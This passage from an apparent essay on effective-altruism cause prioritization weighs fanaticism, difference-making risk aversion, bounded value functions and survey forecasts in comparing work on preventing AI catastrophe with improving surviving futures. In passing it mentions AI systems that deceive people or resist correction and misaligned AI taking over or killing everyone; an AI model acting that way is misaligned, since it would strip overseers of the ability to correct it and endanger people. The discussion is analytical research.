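In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) thinks it more accurate to describe this as a small change in a middling probability than as a tiny probability. A voter slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which was already substantial. Likewise, nobody thinks that extinction is certain unless one particular donor acts. Tarsney argues that people should care about how well things turn out, and for the world as a whole no probability in the example is tiny, although the change in probability is. But he thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to sacrifice a sure benefit for a tiny chance will feel the same about sacrificing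 it for a tiny change in probability.

Anyone following a rule against such sacrifices would have to prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the stakes. Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences. Imagine a million equally likely cases, each starting 1,000,001 small improvements above some baseline. A first trade adds one improvement to every case, then takes 1,000,001 away from case one. A second does the same with case two, and so on. Each trade brings a sure improvement and a one-in-a-million chance of a huge loss, so a person following the rule would accept them all. By the end, every case has gained a million improvements and lost 1,000,001, so the person is certain to be worse off and would want to go back to the beginning.

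Tail discounting and bounded value functions don't produce circular preferences, so they can't satisfy the rule if a better outcome is always possible. If the risk of extinction is in the middle of the range, tail discounting gives small changes in it the same weight as expected value does. Tarsney credits the philosopher Petra Kosonen with similar points about discounting. A ceiling on value can even make someone more willing to give up a sure benefit. Suppose there is a 1% risk of extinction and a 99% chance of common-sense utopia, which has 9 units of good. A donor can either add 0.00001 units to the world whatever happens or lower the risk by one in a million. On the linear view, the sure benefit is slightly better, by 10 to 9. With the ceiling, lowering the risk is about four and a half times as good, because the sure benefit would almost certainly go to a world already near the limit.

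If the risk were 20%, the sure benefit would be better by more than two to one, even with the ceiling, because it would be much more likely to go to a world with nothing else in it. So a person who adopts a bounded value function to avoid fanaticism could have more reason to work on preventing extinction when it is unlikely than when it is likely.

The same reasoning applies to some work on the upside. If a near-best future already has a 10% chance, raising that chance by one in a billion is also a small change to a middling probability. Work on the upside looks more fanatical than work on extinction only if a near-best future is very unlikely whatever people do, with a chance of, say, 0.001%. Some work on s-risks also looks fanatical, because it depends on tiny chances of vast suffering.

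Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a permissive view, on which a person doesn't have to rank every sure benefit against every small change in probability. She can choose the sure benefit many times, as long as she remembers her earlier choices and stops before they leave her worse off for certain. So one donor could rationally decline to pay for a one-in-a-billion reduction in AI risk, and another could rationally accept. Neither would have grounds to treat an equally small increase in the chance of a near-best future differently just because of its size.

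## Does wanting to be sure of making a difference change the answer?

A donor who funds Plan A, which prevents extinction, may worry that humanity would have survived without her donation in four cases out of five. Plan B, which improves futures in which humanity survives, makes a difference in exactly those four cases.

Her worry is difference-making risk aversion, a reluctance to take actions that may achieve nothing or do harm. A person with this attitude judges risk by their own effect, not by the state of the world, and this can reverse the ranking of the two plans. The table applies the risk function r(p) = p² first to the value of the future and then to the difference each plan makes, shown in brackets.

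| | Extinction unless someone acts (20%) | Survival in any case (80%) | REU of the future | REU of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Plan A | 10 (+10) | 10 (+0) | 10 | 0.4 |
| Plan B | 0 (+0) | 12.5 (+2.5) | 8 | 1.6 |

Both plans add 2 points of expected value. Someone who is cautious about the future prefers Plan A by 10 to 8, because she gives extra weight to the case where humanity would die out, which is where Plan A helps. Someone equally cautious about her own effect prefers Plan B by 1.6 to 0.4, because she gives extra weight to the cases where her money does nothing. For Plan A, those are the cases where the world is already safe.

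In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) think that wanting to be sure of making a difference is common among donors who believe they are simply trying to do the most good. They describe a man with $1,000 who thinks that a malaria charity and a deworming charity each have a 50% chance of doing no good. Giving everything to the slightly better charity has the highest expected value, but he splits the money to lower the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%. Another donor gives to global health although she thinks preventing extinction has the higher expected value, because the chance that her $1,000 would prevent it may be one in a trillion trillion.

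### Rethink Priorities' comparison of causes

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy estimated how much good $1,000 would do in seven kinds of project. Two were in global health: malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, and lobbying for road safety laws. Three were in animal welfare: campaigns to free hens from cages, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds. The last two aimed to prevent catastrophes. One was riskier, with a larger expected effect but a lower chance of having any effect and more doubt about whether it would help or harm. Duffy modelled both catastrophe projects twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

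She compared the projects by expected value and under several kinds of caution:

- **REU** applies Buchak's formula to the state of the world. The possible states differ in whether hens and shrimp are sentient and suffering, and in whether an existential catastrophe happens.
- **Difference-making REU** applies the same formula to the change a project brings about, so the cases where it does harm or nothing get extra weight.
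- **Weighted linear utility** also looks at the change a project brings about, but the extra weight depends on how bad a result is and not on its rank among the possible results.
- **Ambiguity aversion** gives extra weight to the worst estimates when averaging many simulated estimates of how much a project changes the risk of catastrophe. This suits donors who are content to lower the risk, even if they never learn whether they prevented anything. She also applied it on top of REU.

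The table shows some of the results, in years of healthy human life (or the equivalent for animals) per $1,000. Figures are rounded down to a power of ten, so "1,000+" means at least 1,000. Risk aversion changes the units, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | REU | REU with strong ambiguity aversion | Difference-making REU, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
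| Riskier catastrophe project, 10,000+ years | 100,000+ | 10,000+ | −10,000 or worse | −100,000 or worse |
| Safer catastrophe project, 10,000+ years | 10,000+ | 1,000+ | 1,000+ | −1,000 or worse |
| Riskier catastrophe project, 100–1,000 years | 1,000+ | 100+ | −100 or worse | −1,000 or worse |
| Safer catastrophe project, 100–1,000 years | 100+ | 10+ | 10+ | −10 or worse |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,000+ | 1,000+ | 100+ | 100+ |
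| Malaria nets | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ |

If the effects last 10,000 years or more, catastrophe projects are 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the next best option, both by expected value and under REU without ambiguity aversion. If the effects last 100 to 1,000 years, the projects are about as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns.

Even slight difference-making risk aversion makes the riskier projects worse than doing nothing, under both difference-making REU and weighted linear utility. The safer projects are still better than doing nothing if the aversion is slight, but not if it is moderate. Duffy describes the level of risk aversion by how high a chance of saving 1,000 people someone would need to prefer it to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral person would take any chance above 1%. Someone who needed at least 3% would fund none of the catastrophe projects under difference-making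 REU.

If the risk function is a power of p, a 3% requirement corresponds to about p^1.3, which is less risk-averse than the p^1.5 that Pettigrew calls moderate. But under this requirement, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe gets about 1/76 of its ordinary weight, while a tiny chance of causing one gets about 1.3 times its ordinary weight. To be better than doing nothing, a project with that chance of success would have to be about 100 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

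A longer future doesn't strengthen the case for the riskier project, because it makes causing a catastrophe worse by as much as it makes preventing one better. Under difference-making REU, the riskier project looks much worse when its effects last longer.

The results therefore depend mostly on how long the effects last and how likely a project is to backfire. A review of the wider research series, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, also identifies how long effects last as a key factor in the value of reducing existential risk. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses, and the study doesn't cover s-risks or how each extra dollar achieves less as a field grows.

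The same caution changes how projects within a single cause compare. Lobbying for road safety laws has about the same expected value as malaria nets but only a 24% chance of success. Low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts its relative value by at least half. Cage-free campaigns do well in almost every case, because hens are very likely to be sentient and there is evidence that the campaigns work.

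### The 2026 model and its AI fund

Rethink Priorities (2026) has since built a model of eight real charitable funds, which it uses to divide donations to its new Cross-Cause Fund. The first round distributed more than $700,000. The model offers several attitudes to risk, and *How the Donor Compass model works* describes one that is sceptical of very good results. Simulated results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full, but above that their weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. This discounting is a form of difference-making caution because it applies to each fund's own impact.

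| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best results discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −0.05 × 10³¹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −0.05 × 10³¹ |
| AI safety | 0.11 × 10³¹ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

All three catastrophe funds become worse than nothing, but the AI fund falls much further. The two scores imply that the best few per cent of its simulated results contribute about 2.8 × 10³¹ and the rest add up to a loss of about 2.7 × 10³¹. For biosecurity, the loss is only about 4% of the gain. So in the model, AI grants are nearly as likely to do enormous harm as enormous good. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* mentions one way grants could do such harm. Many groups try to influence AI policy in the same countries, and a single bad intervention could damage the others' prospects.

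The scores are also negative in large part because the discount removes the best results and keeps the worst. Suppose a fund has a 2% chance of adding 100 units, a 0.1% chance of losing 100, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 1.9, but this discount lowers it to −0.03. Rethink Priorities calls the 2.5% cut-off a judgement call. A donor who distrusts extreme simulations in both directions would get a different answer.

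### Choosing a worse prospect for the world

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean preferring whatever is better for the world. One of their examples uses a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. She has two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
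| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady option | 20 (+10) | 10 (+10) |
| Uneven option | 10 (+0) | 25 (+25) |

The steady option gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and the uneven option gives it an even chance of 10 or 25, so the uneven option stochastically dominates. But a donor who values each option by the expected square root of the difference she makes scores the steady option at 3.16 and the uneven one at 2.5. She would choose the steady option even though it is worse for the world, and would keep choosing it until the uneven option added 40 on tails.

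Her mistake is to ignore when the help arrives. The uneven option doesn't help on heads, when the world is already doing well, but helps a great deal on tails, when it isn't. Someone risk-averse about the world would especially value help on tails.

Tarsney's argument about uncertainty over the rest of the universe suggests that the problem is widespread. This strengthens the objection, which would be weak if it arose only with specially arranged coins. If he is right, donors who refuse long shots because they want to be sure of having an effect often choose a worse prospect for the world, except when the long shot's chance of success is extremely small.

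### When everyone plays safe

The preference can also lead a group to a result that is certain to be worse. In Greaves and colleagues' example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, say equivalent to half a life. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both choose the risky one, exactly one of them will succeed. With the square-root function, each scores the safe project at 1.22 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project and the total benefit is three lives. They would have been certain to save four if both had chosen the risky one.

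The loss could be much greater with more people. Suppose a million donors each have a different project for preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and exactly one of the projects will work. Each donor could instead save one life for certain. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives is worth only 0.008 lives to each donor, so they all take the safe option. Together they save a million lives when they could have saved eight billion.

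Benevolent people can also fail to coordinate, for instance if they have false beliefs about what others will do. Greaves and colleagues set such cases aside because the beliefs are at fault. They find it harder to set aside a case where two people care only about the world but differ in how cautious they are, and again end up with a result that is certain to be worse. Greaves and colleagues admit that this part of their argument isn't conclusive. The coin example is stronger because it needs only one person.

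Ambiguity aversion about one's own effect causes the same trouble in groups. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Two donors each choose an urn, and one ball is drawn from each urn chosen. One donor wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from his is red. A win saves 10 lives with the first urn and 11 with the second. Each donor thinks the chance of winning with the second urn is between 40% and 60%, and pessimistically treats it as 45%. Each therefore values the second urn at 4.95 lives and the first at 5, so both choose the first. Exactly one of them wins when they choose the same urn, so they save 10 lives, when both choosing the second urn would have been certain to save 11.

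Someone who dislikes ambiguity about the state of the world has no such reason to avoid work on catastrophes. Greaves and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to think trying to reduce it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous.

### Can the preference be defended?

Greaves and colleagues suspect that wanting to be sure of making a difference comes from wanting a meaningful life. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while one whose grant turns out to make no difference may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. They don't claim that this wish is immoral. But someone who finds meaning in being benevolent can't consistently pursue that meaning by choosing what is worse for everyone else.

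The wish for meaning doesn't fully explain the attitude either. Many people would object if a billionaire moved money from malnourished children to a project that was 99% likely to achieve nothing. Their objection has little to do with the meaning of the billionaire's life; they think the money would probably be wasted. But spending on something that may never be needed isn't necessarily a waste, and we don't usually call a fire station one because there was no fire that year.

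A better defence is that a donor can often estimate what her grant will do, even though nobody can estimate the total value of the world. Avoiding grants that might fail or backfire could then be a sensible rule of thumb, even for a donor who cares only about how well the world goes. It might also protect her from exaggerated claims about tiny chances of saving everyone.

This works well for choosing between two malaria charities but badly for catastrophes, because the donor knows that her grant will matter only if things would otherwise go terribly. If she considers only her own effect, she ignores that information. If she distrusts a claim about a tiny chance, the remedy is to lower her estimate of that chance and to be equally suspicious of claims about tiny chances of harm. She can then choose whatever is best for the world on the corrected estimates. Wanting to be sure of making a difference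 may still be reasonable for someone giving away their own money, but that gives a government or a large foundation little reason to adopt the same preference.

### Preventing AI catastrophe and improving the long-run future

Donors who still want to be sure of making a difference will find problems with both safety research and work on AI's values, because either could make things worse. Safety research could turn an outright failure into a near miss that causes more suffering, and an attempt to give AI systems better values could lock in a mistake. In *Better difference-making views*, Michael St Jules (2024) argues that this preference may favour doing nothing in general. Almost any action changes the weather slightly, so it might cause one tornado and prevent another. The total risk of tornadoes stays the same, but someone who gives more weight to harm she causes than to harm she prevents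 will see the possible tornado as a reason not to act.

Wanting to be sure of making a difference can count more against one kind of AI work than another, depending first on how success would be spread across possible futures. The next table compares three projects with the same expected value in the scenario where a surviving future has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1. The last column shows how much of that value is left for a donor who needs a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before she will give up saving 10.

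| Project | Chance of making a difference | Share of expected value left |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 1 in 1 million | 0.7% |
| Turn a future worth 1 into one worth 100 | 1.1 in 10 million | 0.7% |
| Add a tiny amount to every surviving future | 80% | 93% |

The preference hardly distinguishes between the two long shots, but it strongly favours a small improvement that is almost certain to happen. Plan B offered such an improvement, which is why it did so well at the start, but few real projects offer one. A donor can't be nearly certain that a law or institution she supports today will still be improving the world in a million years, so most work on the long-run future is a long shot too.

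The chance of harm matters more for these long shots. On this way of counting, someone who prevents extinction is responsible for whatever the survivors do. If more than about one surviving future in 1,700 were as far below zero as the best is above it, this donor would think it better not to prevent extinction. The project that turns a poor future into an excellent one doesn't carry that risk, because people survive whether or not she acts. But it would have to be about 200 times as likely to succeed as to do equal harm. Nobody has good enough evidence to establish such odds for either kind of work.

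Ambiguity aversion probably weakens the case for pursuing AI's best outcomes more than the case for preventing its worst. Researchers can at least test whether AI systems deceive people or resist correction, and nearly everyone agrees that those are bad signs. There are no comparable tests of whether a change in values or institutions will make the distant future better, and people disagree about what better would mean. In Duffy's study, the safer catastrophe project remained worthwhile under strong ambiguity aversion, so well-tested work on AI risk might too. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model can't be used to compare the two kinds of work, because it scores catastrophe funds by the years of life they save, and a project that improved the future without lengthening it would score zero.

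Most of this penalty disappears if people judge the difference they make as a group. Suppose everyone working on AI risk lowers it from 20% to 15%. Together they have a 5% chance of preventing extinction, and with the same degree of caution, their work keeps 39% of its expected value. They would need to be only about three and a half times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, compared with 100 times for a donor with a one-in-a-million chance. Greaves and colleagues note that judging effects jointly also prevents failures like Rio and Renzo's within the group. But they doubt there is a good reason to stop at any particular group, and someone who keeps widening it until it includes everyone is close to caring about how the world turns out.

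## How large a problem is AI on each view?

Anyone who cares about how the world turns out can apply each of these views to the same set of possible futures and compare what is at stake. Five kinds of future are enough to separate the views:

- vast suffering, on an astronomical scale
- extinction, or an empty world run by machines without feelings
- a mediocre future, in which people survive but life is only slightly better than nothing overall
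- a pleasant but limited society, whose people are happy and free but achieve only a small part of what they could
- a near-best future, with at least 90% of the value of the best that humanity could feasibly reach

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about a similar range of outcomes. They told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

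The median answer was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, and the mean for an extremely bad one was 9%. 64% of people gave both extremes some chance. The median for an extremely good outcome had been higher in 2016, at 20%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 with almost the same five options, in which the average for an extremely good outcome was 24%.

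The answers depend on the question's wording and on who is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median was again 5% but the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% for a similar question at a Harvard event, where the audience had chosen to attend.

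More recent surveys cover dangers and benefits separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe needn't be existential, and the question leaves out AI takeovers that kill few people.

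The panel's next round covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. But the experts expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay at about 5.5 out of 10 until 2040. These forecasts concern longer and richer versions of present lives, so they provide little evidence about the chance of a near-best future.

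Some surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as one. Estimates of the worst outcomes also vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a Metaculus forecast from March 2026 that implies about a 3% chance of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100. For the racing scenario, Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses 25% as a cautious alternative.

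### Five outcomes on one scale

The next table gives each outcome an illustrative probability and value. The total chance of catastrophe is 10%, close to the researchers' mean and to the panel's forecast for rapid progress. If there is no catastrophe, the chance of a near-best future is one in ten, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, so the overall chance of one is 9%. This is close to the researchers' 10% for extremely good outcomes, though many researchers may have been imagining something more like the pleasant society. The 1% for vast suffering is a guess, since none of these surveys had a separate question about it.

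| Outcome | Chance | Units of good | Units of bad | Linear value | Value with a ceiling and a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast suffering | 1% | 1 | 100 | −99 | −0.99 |
| Extinction or empty world | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediocre future | 45% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pleasant but limited society | 36% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Near-best future | 9% | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

The linear value is good minus bad. The last column applies a bounded function to that value, using x/(x + 1) when it is zero or above and x/(1 − x) when it is negative.

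To measure the two problems, let U be a view's score for today's prospects. Let C be its score if existential catastrophe became impossible, so that the chances of the three surviving futures rose to 50%, 40% and 10%. Let F be its score if every surviving future became near-best but the 10% chance of catastrophe remained. Then:

Gain from removing catastrophe = C − U

Gain from improving surviving futures = F − U

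With linear values, U = 0.01 × (−99) + 0.09 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.36 × 9 + 0.09 × 99 = 11.61. C is 14 and F is 88.11, so the gains over U are about 2.4 and 76.5.

The table also shows the gain from preventing extinction alone. The 9% chance of extinction is then shared among the other four outcomes in proportion to their chances, so a world saved from extinction has a 1-in-91 chance of vast suffering. Figures are comparable only within a row, and scores for the bounded functions are multiplied by 100 to make them easier to read.

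| View and formula | Prevent extinction only | Remove all catastrophe (C − U) | Improve surviving futures (F − U) | Improvement ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: sum of p × (good − bad) | 1.1 | 2.4 | 76.5 | 32 |
| REU: U = −99 + 99r(0.99) + r(0.9) + 8r(0.45) + 90r(0.09), with r(p) = p² | 0.5 | 2.7 | 77.0 | 28 |
| Ceiling and floor: sum of p × v | 6.2 | 8.1 | 25.3 | 3.1 |
| Ceiling only: the same, but vast suffering stays at −99 | −3.5 | 106 | 25.3 | 0.24 |
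| Bads count 4 times: sum of p × (good − 4 × bad) | 0.6 | 5.1 | 76.5 | 15 |
| Bads count 10 times: sum of p × (good − 10 × bad) | −0.5 | 10.5 | 76.5 | 7.3 |

Improving surviving futures is the larger problem in five of the six rows. The linear ratio of 32 is close to the 36 in MacAskill's example, and it would be about 40 if the mediocre future and the pleasant society were worth almost nothing compared with a near-best future. Someone who thinks the best futures would fill billions of galaxies should probably give those two outcomes such low values.

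REU changes this ratio little because making every surviving future near-best also removes the uncertainty about what survival will bring, which a cautious person values highly. Caution matters much more for smaller projects. On the linear view, moving one percentage point of probability from vast suffering to a mediocre future is worth 1.00, and moving one point from a mediocre future to a near-best one is worth 0.98. Under REU, the figures are 1.99 and 0.24, so averting the suffering is worth about eight times as much.

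With a ceiling and a floor, the two problems are much closer in size. About 70% of the gain from improving surviving futures comes from turning mediocre ones into pleasant ones.

If value has a ceiling but no floor, removing catastrophe becomes four times as important as improving surviving futures, entirely because of the 1% chance of vast suffering. Preventing only extinction does harm on this view, as it does when bads count ten times as much as goods.

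### Which views make AI a bigger problem?

One way to measure the total scale of AI as a problem is to take the gap between today's prospects and a guaranteed near-best future, and divide it by the gap between extinction and a near-best future. The result is 88% on the linear view, 99% under REU, 94% if bads count four times as much, and 106% if they count ten times as much. It is 37% with a ceiling and a floor, and 136% with only a ceiling.

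AI is a much smaller problem on the view with both limits, and a larger one on the view without a floor. Under REU or moderate extra weight on suffering, the problem is about the same size, but vast suffering makes up more of it. Someone who moves from the linear view to either of these has little reason to care much more about AI as a whole, but good reason to change which AI risks they work on.

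This measure counts everything that could keep the future from being near-best, and not all of that is due to AI. People could end up with a mediocre future even without it. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. AI's share of the shortfall in surviving futures is harder to estimate, and that shortfall makes up most of the problem's scale in nearly every row of the table.

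### The chance of vast suffering

The 1% chance of vast suffering is the least certain number in the calculation, and it has a large effect on the result. The next table keeps the total chance of catastrophe at 10% but varies how much of it is vast suffering. Each figure is the gain from improving surviving futures divided by the gain from removing catastrophe.

| View | No chance | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
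|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55 | 51 | 32 | 12 |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 104 | 82 | 28 | 7 |
| Ceiling and floor | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Ceiling only | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Bads count 4 times | 70 | 51 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Bads count 10 times | 153 | 51 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

If the chance of vast suffering is 0.1%, the weight given to suffering doesn't affect how important it is to remove catastrophe. Removing catastrophe prevents a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 units of bad but creates a one-in-ten chance of a surviving future with 1 unit of bad, and these cancel out exactly. Extra weight on suffering makes removing catastrophe more important if vast suffering is more likely than 0.1%, and less important if it is less likely, because most of what is prevented is then extinction.

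The threshold depends on the inputs, especially on how much suffering ordinary surviving futures contain. But it explains how two people who both give suffering ten times the weight of happiness could disagree about whether AI catastrophe deserves more attention. They may differ only in the probability they assign to an extremely unlikely outcome.

### The spread of surviving futures

The average value of a surviving future is 14 in the main calculation, and the next table keeps that average but varies the spread. It shows the same ratios as before, with the chance of vast suffering back at 1%.

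| What survival brings | Linear | REU, r(p) = p² | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A future worth 14 for certain | 32 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The three futures in the main table | 32 | 28 | 3.1 | 0.24 |
| A 14% chance of a near-best future, otherwise nothing of value | 32 | 33 | 32 | 0.76 |

The spread of outcomes doesn't matter to someone with linear values, even if bads get extra weight, as long as the average amounts of good and bad stay the same. But for someone whose values have a ceiling and a floor, it can determine whether removing catastrophe is more important than improving the futures where we survive. If survival guarantees a decent future, removing catastrophe is twice as important. If most surviving futures are worthless, improving them is 32 times as important as removing catastrophe, as on the linear view.

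The surveys offer only indirect evidence about which of these cases is closest to the truth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but a positive effect could still lead to a mediocre future.

### Scale is only part of the case for working on a problem

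No project will solve either problem completely, and one may be much harder than the other. On the linear view, removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe does as much good as closing about 0.03% of the gap in surviving futures. On the view with a ceiling and a floor, it does as much good as closing about 0.3%. Someone could accept every ratio in the table and still work on preventing catastrophe because they doubt that anyone can deliberately change the distant future by even that much.

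Some work also contributes to both goals. Suppose that an advance in alignment makes near-best futures one percentage point more likely, by making mediocre futures 0.5 points less likely, extinction 0.4 points less likely and vast suffering 0.1 points less likely. The linear gain is 1.08, of which 0.59 comes from preventing catastrophes and 0.49 from avoiding mediocre futures. If bads count ten times as much as goods, the gain is 1.94, and more than half of it comes from the small reduction in vast suffering. People could fund this project for different reasons, though they might disagree about a version that made extinction less likely but vast suffering more likely.

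### Combining views when unsure

Few people are certain which of these views is right. One way to combine them is expected choiceworthiness, which treats uncertainty about ethics much like uncertainty about facts. A person multiplies the score each view gives an option by her confidence in that view, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The result depends on how she compares one view's units of value with another's, as it does with Forethought's safety-focused and upside-focused options.

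Suppose a safety project moves five percentage points of probability from extinction to the pleasant society, and an upside project moves one point from a mediocre future to a near-best one. The upside project scores higher on the linear view (0.98 versus 0.45), but the safety project scores higher with a ceiling and a floor (0.045 versus 0.0049).

As written, the two functions assign the same value to the first small amount of good added to an empty world. If that shared value sets the exchange rate between the views, the upside project is the better choice whenever confidence in the linear view is above 7%. The linear view has so much influence because every later unit of good is equally valuable on it, while on the other view each unit adds less value than the one before. The effect is stronger in a larger universe. If a near-best future contained 9 billion units of good, a confidence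 of about one in two billion would be enough.

Another exchange rate makes the gap between extinction and a near-best future equally important on both views. The upside project is then the better choice only if confidence in the linear view is above 88%. This stops the linear view from dominating, but gives great influence to the view with a ceiling and no floor, on which vast suffering is 100 times as bad as a near-best future is good. On that view, removing a 1% risk of vast suffering then matters more than making every surviving future near-best does on the linear view.

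Extra weight on suffering is easier to combine with the linear view, because both can use the same unit of good. Someone who splits her confidence equally between counting bads once and counting them ten times should count them 5.5 times. REU is harder to include, because someone unsure about it has to decide how to handle uncertainty about decision theory as well as ethics.

A moral parliament avoids the need for exchange rates between the views. Each view gets seats in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and she imagines what the delegates would agree to. Suppose the linear view has 20% of the seats and the view with a ceiling and a floor has 80%. A simple majority vote would put all the money into the safety project. If each group controlled its share of the budget, the upside project would get 20%.

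Bargaining might produce something better than either. Delegates who give suffering great weight could support work to prevent extinction on condition that it also reduced the risk of vast suffering. Linear delegates could give up influence over most spending in return for help with the few decisions that might shape the very long run.

A view can't win in the parliament just because its numbers are large, so preventing catastrophe usually gets more support there than under the first exchange rate. But the result depends on the bargaining rules, and a majority vote allows 51% of the seats to override a minority that has far more at stake. Dividing the money is probably a reasonable compromise for a donor with a large budget, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a single career.

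### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate week on a very similar comparison. Users voted on how much they agreed that "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than on increasing the value of futures where we survive. *Discussion Thread* explains that the question was about the next talented person or funder with no prior preference, so it covered tractability and neglectedness as well as scale.

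Voters on the same side often had different reasons. Several who favoured preventing extinction thought improving the future might matter more but saw little hope of doing it. One was uncomfortable about shaping the future at all, because utopias that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today. On the other side, some voters thought the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Others saw no value in creating happy people, or thought extinction already got enough attention.

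The statement's wording was also ambiguous. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so AI systems that killed everyone could themselves count as survivors. One voter therefore treated most work on AI risk as improving futures in which intelligent life survives, and disagreed with the statement despite thinking that AI deserved the most attention. Another ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly. The organiser, Toby Tremlett, said that a world of AI systems without moral value was meant to count as extinction, but a commenter objected that people would still disagree about which systems have moral value.

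The same ambiguity affected the invited speakers at Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Moorhouse put the chance of losing all intelligent life this century at much less than 1%, because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought there was about a 90% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere unless governments enforced a moratorium. He doubted that the AI systems left behind would matter morally.

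These differences can reverse the result. In the five-outcome calculation with linear values, improving surviving futures is about 600 times as important as preventing catastrophe if the chance of extinction is 1% and the chance of vast suffering is zero. If the chance of catastrophe is 90%, with vast suffering at 1%, preventing catastrophe is worth 13.6 points and improving surviving futures is worth 8.5.

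Mogensen also pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas later events could undo an improvement in values or institutions unless something locks it in. MacAskill replied that such a lock-in is considerably more likely this century than extinction, perhaps because AI enforces the rules of a lasting regime. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely.

MacAskill also expected governments to spend more on preventing extinction as the danger became clearer. He argued that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, judging by the values US agencies place on preventing deaths. He saw almost no comparable demand for making good use of resources beyond the solar system. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions could be applied at that scale. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker,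 suggested another reason for the difference in support, describing attempts to change humanity's long-run course as roughly "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values".

MacAskill defended the linear view with reservations. He thought it would be problematic to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected value. But he found views on which extra good counts for less "also really problematic", and said he had no positive view he was excited about.
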